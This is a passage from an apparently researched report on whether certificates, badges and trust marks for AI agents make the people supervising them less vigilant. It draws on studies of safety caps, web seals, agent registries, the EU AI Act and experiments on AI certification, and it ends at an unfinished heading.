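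Viscusi suggested that parents had left difficult caps off the bottles, kept capped bottles within easier reach, and become less careful with products that had no safety cap. Suppose, for illustration, that children get hold of aspirin 1,000 times a year and other painkillers without safety caps 1,000 times a year, and swallow some 10% of the time, causing 100 poisonings from each. Safety caps then halve the risk for aspirin to 5%, but parents leave both products within reach twice as often. Aspirin poisonings stay at 100, and poisonings from the other painkillers rise to 200.

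| Product | Times children get hold of it | Chance of poisoning each time | Poisonings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin, now capped | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Uncapped painkillers | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |

The cap works, but aspirin poisonings stay the same and total poisonings rise from 200 to 300. Similarly, if the database employee's company verified one agent, she might become less careful with all of them. This is plausible because people in the 2019 monitoring experiment paid equal attention to unequal displays.

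Poisoning rates can't show how carefully parents stored their medicines, which weakens Viscusi's argument. The rise after 1972 could have had other causes, such as families becoming more likely to report poisonings. Viscusi's follow-up, *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985), still attributes part of the caps' ineffectiveness to parental carelessness, but concedes that the caps' precise effect can't be separated from other changes in behaviour during the 1970s.

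The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) reached a much more favourable conclusion about the caps. Its *National Poison Prevention Week Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* (1993) states that they may have saved about 700 children since the early 1970s, an estimate that allows for changes in how much medicine people consumed and for the general decline in accidental deaths among children.

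The two findings may both be right. CPSC counted deaths from aspirin and prescription medicines, while the largest harm Viscusi reported was in fatal and non-fatal poisonings combined, some of them from products without caps. A cap might delay a child long enough to prevent a fatal dose but not a poisoning. CPSC's estimate therefore weakens the claim that the caps did more harm than good, but some parents may still have become less careful.

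Even if they did, they may have misunderstood what the caps could do. Safe Kids (2020), a child-safety organisation, still reminds parents that child-resistant containers slow children down but are not child-proof. Viscusi thought it possible but unlikely that fully rational decisions had produced such a large effect. The lulling effect is therefore weak evidence that people take too little care when they understand a safeguard correctly.

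A parent might also leave the cap off because it is a nuisance, even if it doesn't reassure them. Similarly, an employee who finds approval prompts tedious might switch them off even if she distrusts the agent, and removing the agent's badge would not change her mind.

### Why pilots followed the certified source

Pilots are more likely than shoppers or parents to know what certification involves. Many use tablet applications, known as electronic flight bags, alongside the certified instruments in the panel. *An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts* asked 108 airline, corporate and private pilots about times when their information sources had conflicted. The most common conflicts were about weather, typically between a certified panel system and an uncertified application.

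Most pilots trusted the certified system because they considered it accurate, reliable and up to date, and because they knew about the source. Most also acted on it, because they trusted it, because their training and the rules required them to use it, and because it indicated the more dangerous situation.

Pilots can follow the certified source without checking less. These pilots had noticed that the two sources disagreed, as a vigilant supervisor should. Acting on the more alarming source can also be sensible regardless of certification, because flying into a storm is usually far worse than taking an unnecessary detour. To tell whether pilots were responding to the certification or to the warning, researchers would need cases in which the uncertified application warned of danger and the certified system did not.

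The pilots reported their own past decisions, so the survey can't establish which source was right or how many conflicts they never noticed. It does show that certification can come with training, legal duties and experience of a system's accuracy, which give people reasons to rely on the system. A "Verified agent" badge that an administrator can grant without a test comes with none of these. The pilots' reliance on certified instruments is therefore a poor guide to how the employee will or should respond to the badge.

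### What people infer when there is no warning

Because people overlooked or misread positive marks, Thompson and colleagues recommend active warnings, such as a full page that interrupts the user when a site looks suspicious. But as in the coding experiment, people may then conclude that items without a warning are safe.

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, studied this with news headlines. They argue that even a perfectly rational reader could draw this conclusion, because a headline without a warning might be one that fact-checkers have examined and found to be true. In a simplified version of their model, fact-checkers make no mistakes and put warnings on a share k of false headlines. If a reader initially gives a headline a probability t of being true, the probability once she sees that it has no warning is

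t ÷ [t + (1 − t) × (1 − k)].

If half of all headlines are true and fact-checkers flag half of the false ones, the probability that an unflagged headline is true rises from 50% to 67%. Readers are therefore justified in trusting unflagged headlines more, but they will trust them too much if they overestimate how many false headlines the fact-checkers catch.

In the first experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the headlines with warnings received an average rating of 0.187, compared with 0.220 for false headlines in the group that saw no warnings. But participants who saw warnings gave higher ratings to the other headlines, with averages of 0.229 for false headlines without a warning and 0.542 for true headlines, compared with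 0.220 and 0.530 in the group that saw no warnings. Both increases were small, perhaps because the warning was easy to miss. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, 21.5% thought that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

The second experiment used a large red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing.

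| Headline | No stamps on any headline | "FALSE" stamps on some headlines |
|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% |

The stamps still reduced sharing of false headlines overall. With three-quarters of the false headlines stamped, people would have shared about 21% of all false headlines instead of 30%. But if both effects stayed the same size, stamping fewer than about a third of false headlines would increase total sharing of false news. That risk may be smaller, because the model predicts a weaker side effect when fact-checkers catch fewer false headlines.

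The same reasoning applies to an interface that flags only risky actions. Suppose the database agent gets 20 of 1,000 requests wrong, and an automatic check flags 12 of the 20 and none of the sound requests. The remaining 988 requests contain eight errors, a rate of 0.8%, down from 2%. The employee is right to worry less about each one, but with the earlier costs, checking is worthwhile above 0.5%, so she should still open them. If she believes that the check catches 90% of errors, she will estimate the remaining error rate at 0.2% and skip them all. Skipping them would cost the company about 1,200 dollars more per 1,000 requests than checking them.

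Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy. A third group saw "FALSE" stamps on most false headlines and "TRUE" stamps on most true ones, which made it clear that nobody had checked the unstamped ones. The side effect reversed slightly, and this group was less willing to share unstamped headlines than the group that saw no stamps.

For the database agent, the equivalent would be to distinguish requests the automatic check has examined from those it has not. "Birth dates compared: no conflict" would be a safer label than "Checked", which the employee could misread as a judgement on the whole merge, much as shoppers misread the padlock. She would also need to know how many bad merges have matching birth dates. The headline experiments measured belief and willingness to share, so it remains untested whether such labels would make her open more unflagged records.

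## Do trust marks pick out the safer systems?

The database employee is right to open fewer records for badged agents only if those agents make so few errors that checking is no longer worth the effort. Badged agents may not be that reliable, even if everyone understands what the badge means, because the developers who seek a badge may not be the ones who deserve it.

### Certified websites that were worse than the rest

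In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that certified their privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified and uncertified sites among about half a million of the most popular. It used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically and had Edelman on its advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

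| Sites | Number | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman checked whether this was because TRUSTe's members ran complex sites, which can fail an automatic test in more ways. Among sites with forms or downloads, the gap was smaller but still statistically significant. Sites with the rival BBBOnLine seal did better, but that figure rests on three untrustworthy sites, and the difference could be due to chance.

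Edelman attributes TRUSTe's result to *adverse selection*, in which the worst candidates are the keenest to take part. A site that makes money from visitors' email addresses may gain a lot from a seal, whereas a famous shop gains little. Such a site must still pass the certifier's review, but TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. It charged members up to 7,999 dollars a year, so it lost revenue when it turned a site away. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, but it had issued only 631 certificates and later closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

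TRUSTe objected to Edelman's findings on its blog, arguing that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes rated good sites as untrustworthy. Such errors would explain the gap only if they affected certified sites more than others. But TRUSTe's objection to using SiteAdvisor as the measure had some merit, because TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a member could send. Giving an address to one certified site, Maxmoolah.com, led to 485 emails a week, and the site's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses. The seal, like the padlock, could therefore be accurate and still mislead visitors.

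TRUSTe's membership also got worse over time. SiteAdvisor later rated none of its 28 members from January 1998 as untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members from January 2006. (That figure is below 5.4% because it includes members outside the sample of popular sites.) Edelman suggests that users learn slowly, so later members could benefit from a reputation that earlier ones had earned. The comparison uses recent ratings for every year, so it assumes that sites did not change their behaviour.

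### When does a badge lower the risk?

A badge is good news about an agent only if safe agents obtain it more often than unsafe ones. How often they obtain it depends on how many apply as well as how many pass. If u is the share of all agents that are unsafe, Bayes' rule gives the share of badged agents that are unsafe:

(u × Aᵤ × Pᵤ) ÷ [(u × Aᵤ × Pᵤ) + ((1 − u) × Aₛ × Pₛ)]

Here Aᵤ and Aₛ are the shares of unsafe and safe agents whose developers apply, and Pᵤ and Pₛ are the shares of those applicants that pass.

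Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 agents are unsafe, and an audit passes 95% of safe applicants and 20% of unsafe ones. The table shows what happens if all the agents apply, if unsafe agents are more likely to apply than safe ones, and if the audit is also lax.

| Scenario | Safe agents with badge | Unsafe agents with badge | Unsafe share with badge | Unsafe share without badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents apply | 8,550 | 200 | 2.3% | 64% |
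| 90% of unsafe and 30% of safe agents apply | 2,565 | 180 | 6.6% | 11.3% |
| Same applicants, but the audit passes 80% of unsafe ones | 2,565 | 720 | 21.9% | 4.2% |

The audit is equally strict in the first two scenarios, but a badged agent is almost three times as likely to be unsafe in the second as in the first. In the third, badged agents are more likely to be unsafe than unbadged ones, as was the case for websites with the TRUSTe seal. With these applicants, badged agents are no longer the safer group once the audit passes more than about 32% of unsafe agents.

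Suppose safe agents get 0.2% of requests wrong and unsafe ones get 10% wrong. Without badges, the average error rate is 1.2%. Badged agents average 0.42% in the first scenario, which is just below the employee's checking threshold of 0.5%, so she could skip routine checks. They average 0.84% in the second and 2.3% in the third, so she should keep checking in both. To decide how to treat the badge, she needs to know both the audit's pass rates and which developers applied.

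A missing badge is also stronger evidence that an agent is unsafe when all agents apply for one. In that scenario, every agent without a badge failed the audit, and 64% of them are unsafe. A missing badge is only weak evidence when most safe agents never apply.

### Registries where anyone can rate an agent

ERC-8004 is a protocol for registering AI agents on a blockchain so that people and other agents can find and rate them. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined its use on the blockchains Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from its launch in January 2026 to 13 May. By then, 173,473 agents were registered. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that declared a service. Many of the rest were placeholders, so a registry entry is poor evidence that a working agent exists.

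The protocol also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work, but the researchers found no working version on these blockchains, which left reputation scores. An agent's owner can't rate it directly, but can create another wallet and rate it from there. Reviewers don't have to show that they used the agent, and at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task.

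The scores are also easy to manipulate. The registry computes a plain average and accepts ratings far above 100. If an agent has nine ratings that average 60, a single rating of 360 raises its average to 90. If the registry capped ratings at 100, the same increase would take 27 perfect ratings, which would cost about 7 cents in total at the median cost on Base of about a quarter of a cent each. Most agents would need far fewer, because they have few ratings and their averages are already high. The median agent would need one perfect rating to reach 90.

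Xiong and colleagues looked for groups of reviewers whose wallets had received their first funds from the same source, a possible sign that one operator controls them. These reviewers wrote 41% of the ratings on Ethereum, 96% on BNB Smart Chain and 93% on Base. Without those ratings, 87% of the rated agents on Base would have had none. Shared funding doesn't prove coordination, since a platform might pay for its users' first transactions. But the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels across many agents, which is more typical of automated rating than of independent reviews.

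The ratings don't all measure the same thing. Some reviewers rated agents out of 5, others rated them out of 100, and some used the field to record revenue in dollars. The protocol's designers deliberately let reviewers choose their own scales. They warned against averaging ratings from unknown reviewers and expected other services to filter them. A company that displayed the raw average beside an approve button would be ignoring that warning.

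The study did not test the agents' work, so it can't show whether highly rated agents were worse than others, as Edelman could for websites. It does show that owners of bad agents can buy high scores as easily as owners of good ones. In terms of the audit example, safe and unsafe agents have similar pass rates, so the score does little to distinguish them.

### Why good agents may gain nothing from being good

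Agents also advertise their own skills through protocols such as MCP and A2A, which let them call tools and one another. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, points out that these listings have no field for how often the agent succeeds, so a good agent and a bad one can publish the same description.

Mittal compares this to the used-car market that the economist George Akerlof analysed in 1970. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars then withdraw them, which lowers the average price further. In Mittal's simulation, a provider can pay to raise an agent's reliability from 55% to 92%. If half the providers do so, customers who can't tell the agents apart expect 73.5% reliability from each one. A provider who pays gets no more business than one who doesn't, so providers stop paying and reliability falls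 to about 55%.

A test that is harder for bad agents to pass than for good ones can deter overclaiming. Let g be what a bad agent's provider gains when customers take the agent for a good one, and c the extra cost of making a bad agent pass. Overclaiming stops being worthwhile when c > g. In the simulation, the share of providers that overclaim drops from a majority to almost none as c passes g. A questionnaire audit would probably not meet this condition, because filling in the questionnaire is about as easy for a bad developer as for a good one.

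Mittal chose the simulation's reliabilities and costs, so it illustrates the argument but doesn't show how real markets behave. Real customers might notice bad work and go elsewhere, which would reward good providers even without a test. The paper also points out that language models judge their own competence poorly, so an agent can advertise a skill it lacks without anyone being dishonest. Testing the agents could remove those listings, but punishing fraud would not.

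### What do AI certificates attest?

Certificates for AI often concern an organisation's procedures. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. A certificate means an auditor found that the organisation met those requirements. It doesn't give an error rate for any particular agent. Good procedures may lead to better agents, but the employee would need separate evidence that the agent she is dealing with merges records correctly.

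The EU's AI Act will introduce a mark for individual systems. With this CE marking, the provider itself indicates that a system conforms to the Act's requirements and other applicable laws, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission's *Article 48* requires a digital version for systems that people use digitally, if they can easily reach it through the interface or another electronic route. An identification number follows the mark if a notified body, an authorised outside assessor, was responsible for the assessment.

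The CE marking applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Merging duplicate customer records is not among them, so the database agent would probably have no CE marking. For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, providers assess their own systems without a notified body, according to a summary by the compliance publisher The Art of Service. But biometric systems need an outside assessment unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications.

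As of December 2026, the high-risk rules do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

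The delay came partly because the technical standards were late. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. By October 2026, only one such standard for the Act was available, and it covers quality management at organisations that provide AI systems. The standards that providers could use to test the system itself were still in development.

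A compulsory mark largely removes the problem of who applies, because every provider of a high-risk system needs it, but it may do little to distinguish one system from another. If every agent in the earlier example applied, and providers' self-assessments passed 95% of safe agents and 90% of unsafe ones, 9.5% of marked agents would be unsafe, compared with 10% of all agents. The mark would be almost as uninformative as the padlock became once nearly every website had one.

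The law could still make systems safer by forcing providers to improve them before sale. If it cut the share of unsafe systems from 10% to 3%, supervisors would have good reason to check less, even though the mark would not help them choose between two systems. But the Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, so a CE marking is a poor reason to stop overseeing one.

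### How a certificate goes out of date

An audit examines an agent at one time, while the badge may stay beside the approve button for years. Three kinds of change can make the database agent's badge misleading:

- **Model:** The developer replaces the underlying language model, and the new one is worse at telling apart customers who share a name.
- **Tools:** The agent gains a tool for emailing customers and can now make mistakes that the auditor never tested for.
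- **Permissions:** The company lets the agent delete records permanently. Its error rate stays the same, but costlier errors lower the employee's checking threshold.

Mittal calls the first of these problems drift, and notes that a provider can change the model behind a listing without changing the listing. Suppose 2.3% of badged agents are unsafe on the day of the audit, developers update their agents every month, and each update has a 1% chance of making a safe agent unsafe. If nobody repairs the unsafe agents, 13% are unsafe after a year. Agents without badges get worse too, so badged agents are still safer on average, but an employee who relies on the original figure underestimates the risk almost sixfold. With the error rates from the audit example, one round of updates raises the average error rate for badged agents from 0.42% to 0.52%, which is above her checking threshold.

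The AI Act addresses part of this problem. *Article 44* limits certificates from notified bodies to five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the listed uses, although the provider can request an extension after a reassessment. *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The German technology organisation VDE explains that this doesn't apply to changes the provider planned and documented in advance. A system could therefore keep its mark after a model update that stays within those plans.

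Mittal proposes a stricter rule for agents. Each listing would include a measured reliability, the test behind it, the model version and an expiry date, perhaps 30 days away. If the version changed, the earlier evidence would not count until someone tested the agent again. Frequent tests cost money, and a provider could still hide a change by keeping the old version number. But the rule would at least keep honest providers from displaying a badge based on tests of an earlier version.

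### Can people use a partly informative label?

Even an informative mark helps only if people know how much weight to give it. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested this with 330 people who each made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones ("lemons") 15%. Participants earned money for each correct answer and were told immediately whether each answer was right.

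Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw each system's accuracy on a test. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the lemons, which still did badly on real cases. Any system with a low score was therefore a lemon, but the chance that a high-scoring system was good depended on how many lemons there were.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Lemons among those with high scores | Right if chosen at random | Right if chosen from high scores |
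|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 of 8 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 2 of 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 3 of 4 | 23% | 34% |

The researchers compared participants with an ideal decision-maker who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. Based on earlier studies, they assumed that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own. An ideal decision-maker with that accuracy should hand over every decision when there are three lemons and none when there are nine. With six, she should hand over decisions only if she can see the scores.

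Participants delegated 60%, 48% and 33% of decisions as the number of lemons rose, averaged across those who saw scores and those who didn't. They adjusted in the right direction, but much too little. Seeing the scores made no measurable difference to how often they delegated, even with six lemons, where the scores should have mattered most. Participants were not told how many lemons there were, and their estimates did not improve significantly with experience. Those who saw scores could have worked out the number, because they knew that a third of lemons scored high. For instance, six low scores implied nine lemons.

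The scores helped people choose between systems. Participants who saw the scores got about 1.2 more answers right out of ten with three lemons and 0.8 more with six. With nine, the gain was 0.3, which could be due to chance.

Erlei and colleagues also report that participants given scores chose lemons too often, by 15 percentage points when there were six lemons and 55 when there were nine. The second figure is too large to be a gap from the Bayesian benchmark, because someone who always picks a high-scoring system gets a lemon 75% of the time when there are nine, and 75 plus 55 is more than 100. The figures make sense if the researchers divided the number of high-scoring lemons by all ten systems, not just the high-scoring ones, which gives benchmarks of 20% and 30%. Participants would then have chosen lemons about 35% and 85% of the time, close to the 33% and 75% expected from following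 the scores. On that reading, people used the scores fairly well to pick a system, and their main mistake was to delegate at all when nearly every system was bad.

Another group faced nine lemons but also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the one good system with certainty. When they delegated, they almost always chose that system. But they delegated only 58% of decisions, which was too few given that the system was right 90% of the time.

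The experiment measured delegation rather than vigilance, because participants couldn't inspect an AI's answer before accepting it. Its lemons were also right only 15% of the time, which is worse than guessing and rare in real products. But the employee faces a similar problem when she sees a badge. She may sensibly prefer a badged agent to an unbadged one, yet trust the badge just as much when three in four badged agents are bad as when one in eight are.

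## What happens to users when an AI system carries a certificate?

Most experiments on AI certificates measure how much people say they trust a system, and few record how people check it. One experiment measured trust, vigilance and reliance in 644 participants, who used an AI system online to identify bacterial infestations. Each participant's system was either certified or uncertified, and either reliable or unreliable. The figures below come from *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI of the academic study of the same name.

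Before anyone used the system, average trust was 3.53 with the certificate and 3.19 without it. Average vigilance was 3.67 with the certificate and 3.87 without. After people used the system, the certificate had no direct effect on either score, and the system's reliability during use was the strongest predictor of both.

OwnYourAI describes the first differences as a 10.7% rise in trust and a 5.2% fall in vigilance, but percentage changes mean little on a questionnaire scale with no true zero. If the ratings ran from 1 to 5, the certificate raised trust by about a twelfth of the scale and lowered vigilance by about a twentieth.

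### Was vigilance observed or self-reported?

The vigilance scores from before use must be self-reports, because participants had no output to inspect yet. They probably come from a questionnaire. *Development and validation of the Trust in AI Scale (TAIS)* describes one with six parts: ability, integrity, transparency, unbiasedness, vigilance and global trust. Its developers started with 57 statements, cut them to 30 after a study of 883 people, and tested the result on another 1,204. Older trust questionnaires correlated with the scale's general trust factor but much less with specific parts, especially vigilance, so people can trust a system and still intend to watch it closely.

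The certificate therefore made people say they would be slightly less watchful. Their answers may not reflect how carefully they actually looked. In the circuit-board experiment, students who worked with the robot reported high effort but still seemed to miss more defects.

### How can people be less vigilant and rely on the AI better?

Participants who used the certified system followed correct advice more often, especially when the system was unreliable. The measure was relative AI reliance, which covers only cases where the AI was right. OwnYourAI concludes that certificates can support appropriate reliance.

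However, anyone who follows all advice more readily will also score higher on this measure. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and a certificate raises a person's chance of switching to the AI's answer, when it differs from her first one, from 50% to 65%, whether the AI is right or wrong.

| System | Cases in which the AI is right | Correct decisions without certificate | Correct decisions with certificate |
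|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 80 of 100 | 50 | 59 |
| Unreliable | 40 of 100 | 50 | 47 |

Relative AI reliance rises from 0.50 to 0.65 in both rows, but with the unreliable system her decisions get worse.

A more favourable explanation is that a certificate might persuade people to keep considering a machine's advice after they see it make mistakes. People often dismiss such a machine, as the students searching for camouflaged soldiers did. If the certificate raised switching to 65% when the AI was right but left it at 50% when the AI was wrong, the person with the unreliable system would get 56 decisions right instead of 47.

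OwnYourAI reports no result for relative self-reliance, which covers cases where the AI was wrong and would show which explanation is correct. The reported gain is good for people who would otherwise have ignored sound advice, but it is not evidence that the certificate helped anyone catch an error.

### When a certified system disappoints

A certificate also raises expectations, which an unreliable system fails to meet. Psychologists call the gap between what people expected and what they got an *expectation violation*. In the bacteria experiment, unreliable systems produced larger negative violations when they were certified, and these violations lowered trust.

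The certificate had no direct effect on trust after use, but it can still lower trust indirectly by raising expectations that the system then fails to meet. Suppose people expect an uncertified system to be right 75% of the time and a certified one 85%, and both turn out to be right 60% of the time. The shortfall is 15 percentage points for the uncertified system and 25 for the certified one. If every 10 points of shortfall lower trust by 0.2, this indirect effect lowers trust in the certified system by an extra 0.2.

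A developer would see that as a drawback, but it may be useful for supervision, since people should lose trust in a system that performs badly. But they have to notice the errors first. Suppose the database agent errs in 2% of requests and the employee catches 80% of the errors in those she checks. She will find about one error for every 63 requests she checks. If the badge leads her to check only one request in five, she will handle more than 300 requests, on average, before an error first violates her expectations.

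### Certified and proven investment advisers

*Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) found almost none of these effects. In the study, 520 people in Germany imagined inheriting 100,000 euros and decided how much of it an adviser should invest for them. Three groups had an AI adviser called FinBot, and the fourth had a certified human adviser.

One FinBot came with no information about its quality. Another carried a certificate from TÜV, a German testing organisation best known for inspecting cars. TÜV has an AI department, but it was not yet certifying AI systems, so the researchers made up the certificate. The third had passed *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every possible input, whereas testing covers only a sample of inputs. A proof could guarantee, for example, that an adviser never recommends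 a risky portfolio to a client who wants to avoid risk, but not that the portfolio makes money.

| Average | No quality information | Certified | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Mistrust (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 3.93 | 3.92 |
| Dependability (1 to 7) | 4.43 | 4.45 | 4.41 |
| Sense of knowing how the adviser works (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 |
| Mean investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |
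| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 |

Only participants' sense of knowing how the adviser works differed significantly, and the clear difference was between the verified FinBot and the one with no information. This isn't necessarily an improvement, because a proof may make people feel that they understand a system when they don't. The researchers had not explained formal verification at length, and they did not test whether participants' understanding was accurate.

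The abstract highlights the median investment of 65,000 euros in the verified adviser. (It also gives participants' budget as 10,000 euros, which must be a slip for 100,000.) But the differences in investment could easily have arisen by chance, with p-values of 0.538 and 0.417 in two tests. People favoured round sums such as 50,000 and 80,000 euros, so a few different choices near the middle can change the median substantially. The means were much closer together than the medians, and individual investments varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 31,000 euros.

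This null result doesn't rule out a modest effect. Based on the reported averages and spread, the certificate could have lowered the mean investment by as much as about 5,000 euros or raised it by as much as about 10,000. The trust scores are more precise. The certificate's effect on them plausibly lies between a fall of 0.31 and a rise of 0.11, which excludes the rise of 0.34 in the bacteria experiment. If both experiments used the same five-point scale, as seems likely, chance alone is unlikely to explain the conflict.

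The result for vigilance is harder to interpret. Tausch and colleagues list the vigilance part of the Trust in AI Scale but no separate questionnaire for mistrust, so what they call "mistrust" may be vigilance. The weak correlation between mistrust and trust (−0.27) fits that interpretation. If mistrust here does mean vigilance, the certificate lowered reported vigilance by 0.04, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.22 to a rise of 0.14. That range only just includes the fall of 0.20 seen in the bacteria experiment.

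Half the participants then read that their money had gained 10% a year over five years, and half that it had lost 3% a year. Those with gains trusted the adviser more, by 1.25 standard deviations, and rated its dependability at 4.91, compared with 3.42 among those with losses. Reported mistrust also differed, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The text had attributed the result partly to market conditions, so people probably gave the outcome too much weight. Investment losses are a less direct measure of a system's quality than errors in identifying bacteria, because a good adviser can lose money in a bad market.

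Trust in the certified or verified FinBot did not clearly fall more after losses than trust in the plain one. One test suggested that the fall differed among the four advisers, but no two differed reliably in follow-up comparisons. The researchers suspect that trust in the human adviser fell the most. The extra disappointment seen in the bacteria experiment did not appear here.

### Why do the results conflict?

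Earlier studies also disagree. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski and colleagues, 2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed a representative sample of 302. Labels increased trust in AI systems and willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were high. But *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online experiment, found that seals generally made no difference to trust, except among people who trusted the organisation that issued the seal.

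A seal should do little to reassure people who distrust its issuer. *A consumer perspective of AI certification* (2024) found that consumers approve more of non-profit certifiers than of for-profit ones. Yet TÜV is one of the best-known testing bodies in Germany, and its name didn't help FinBot. Perhaps a reputation for inspecting cars doesn't carry over to investment software. The issuer may also matter less than the 2024 result suggests, because researchers can't randomly assign people to trust an organisation, and those who trust certifiers may be more open to reassurance of any kind.

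**Prior trust.** Some researchers have proposed a "trust tipping point", above which a label adds no further trust. Tausch and colleagues describe work on web seals by Adam and colleagues (2020), in which a label raised trust in a site only up to a certain level of trustworthiness. This could explain why a certificate has no effect on a system people already trust. It can't easily explain the conflict between the two experiments above, because average trust without a certificate was almost the same in both (3.19 for the bacteria system and 3.16 for FinBot).

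FinBot's clients had no money at risk, which the researchers regard as a weakness. If labels matter more when more is at stake, real money might have produced an effect. But the 2023 survey also used hypothetical scenarios, and labels still changed people's answers.

The most promising explanation for the missing effect seems to be the wording of FinBot's certificate. It came with an explanation that FinBot met certain standards and followed appropriate processes, but that "this does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". Anyone who read that disclaimer had little reason to expect better investments. Without it, people might well have expected them. In a 1999 study that Tausch and colleagues recount, Houston and Taylor found that a web seal vouching for a shop's business and security practices raised shoppers' expectations of the products. If this explanation is right, the disclaimer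 worked. Nobody has tested it, since no group saw the certificate without the disclaimer.

A survey about certification labels draws people's attention to the labels. FinBot's clients had a portfolio, a simulated interview and a decision to think about, and the researchers couldn't tell how many clients used the certificate to make that decision. Similarly, the web padlock made a difference mainly among people who mentioned it.

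A certificate's wording also affects what it can achieve without misleading users. Scharowski and colleagues' interviews suggested that labels can ease worries about privacy and data protection, but that worries about the AI's performance are harder to address. The database employee's concern is performance, so a badge that covers only data protection should not change how many merges she checks.

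### Approval and the wish for a second opinion

An experiment on medical AI shows that trust is a poor guide to whether people intend to check. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* tested how different information about an AI device affected people's answers to four questions. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the information made people more likely to agree, and one below 1 means it made them less likely to. A dash means the article reports no clear effect.

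| Information | Would trust the results | Would have doubts | Would seek a second opinion | Would use the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert endorsement | 1.30 | – | – | – |
| High performance (compared with low) | 1.48 | 0.77 | – | 1.59 |
| Regulatory approval | – | 0.61 | 0.63 | 1.73 |
| Oversight by a health professional | – | – | 0.75 | 1.47 |

Regulatory approval made people less likely to want a second opinion but did not clearly raise their trust in the results. For example, if 60% of people would seek a second opinion about a device with no mention of approval, an odds ratio of 0.63 would reduce that to about 49%.

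Information about high performance had the opposite pattern. It raised trust but did not clearly reduce the wish for a second opinion, even though performance is more direct evidence of how likely a device is to be wrong. One possible reason is that approval and professional oversight both imply that someone else has checked or will check, which makes a second opinion seem redundant. A second inspection seemed redundant in the same way to people who inspected after a nearly faultless colleague.

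Approval hardly changed patients' reported trust, so a study that asked only about trust would have missed the drop in their intention to seek a second opinion. Patients who say they would skip a second opinion might still seek one after a frightening diagnosis. The drop may also be reasonable if approval removes the worst devices.

### Grades in place of a pass mark

A label with several grades can distinguish between systems that would all earn the same single badge. Pfeuffer (2026) studied graphical and text versions of three-level labels for the data security and privacy of hypothetical AI products.

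In principle, grades could save the database employee effort. Suppose agents come in three equally common grades, with error rates of 0.3%, 1% and 4%, and checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 0.5%. If one badge covers the top two grades, badged agents have an average error rate of 0.65%, and she should check them all. If each grade had its own badge, she could skip routine checks on the top grade.

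Grades can lead people to check the right systems only if they describe errors. An agent can protect customers' data perfectly and still merge the wrong customers' records, and users may read an "A" for privacy as an "A" for everything. Pfeuffer's experiment examined trust, the value people attached to a product and their anxiety about AI, so it was not designed to show whether grades improve people's choice of which systems to check.

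### Warnings that change opinions more than behaviour

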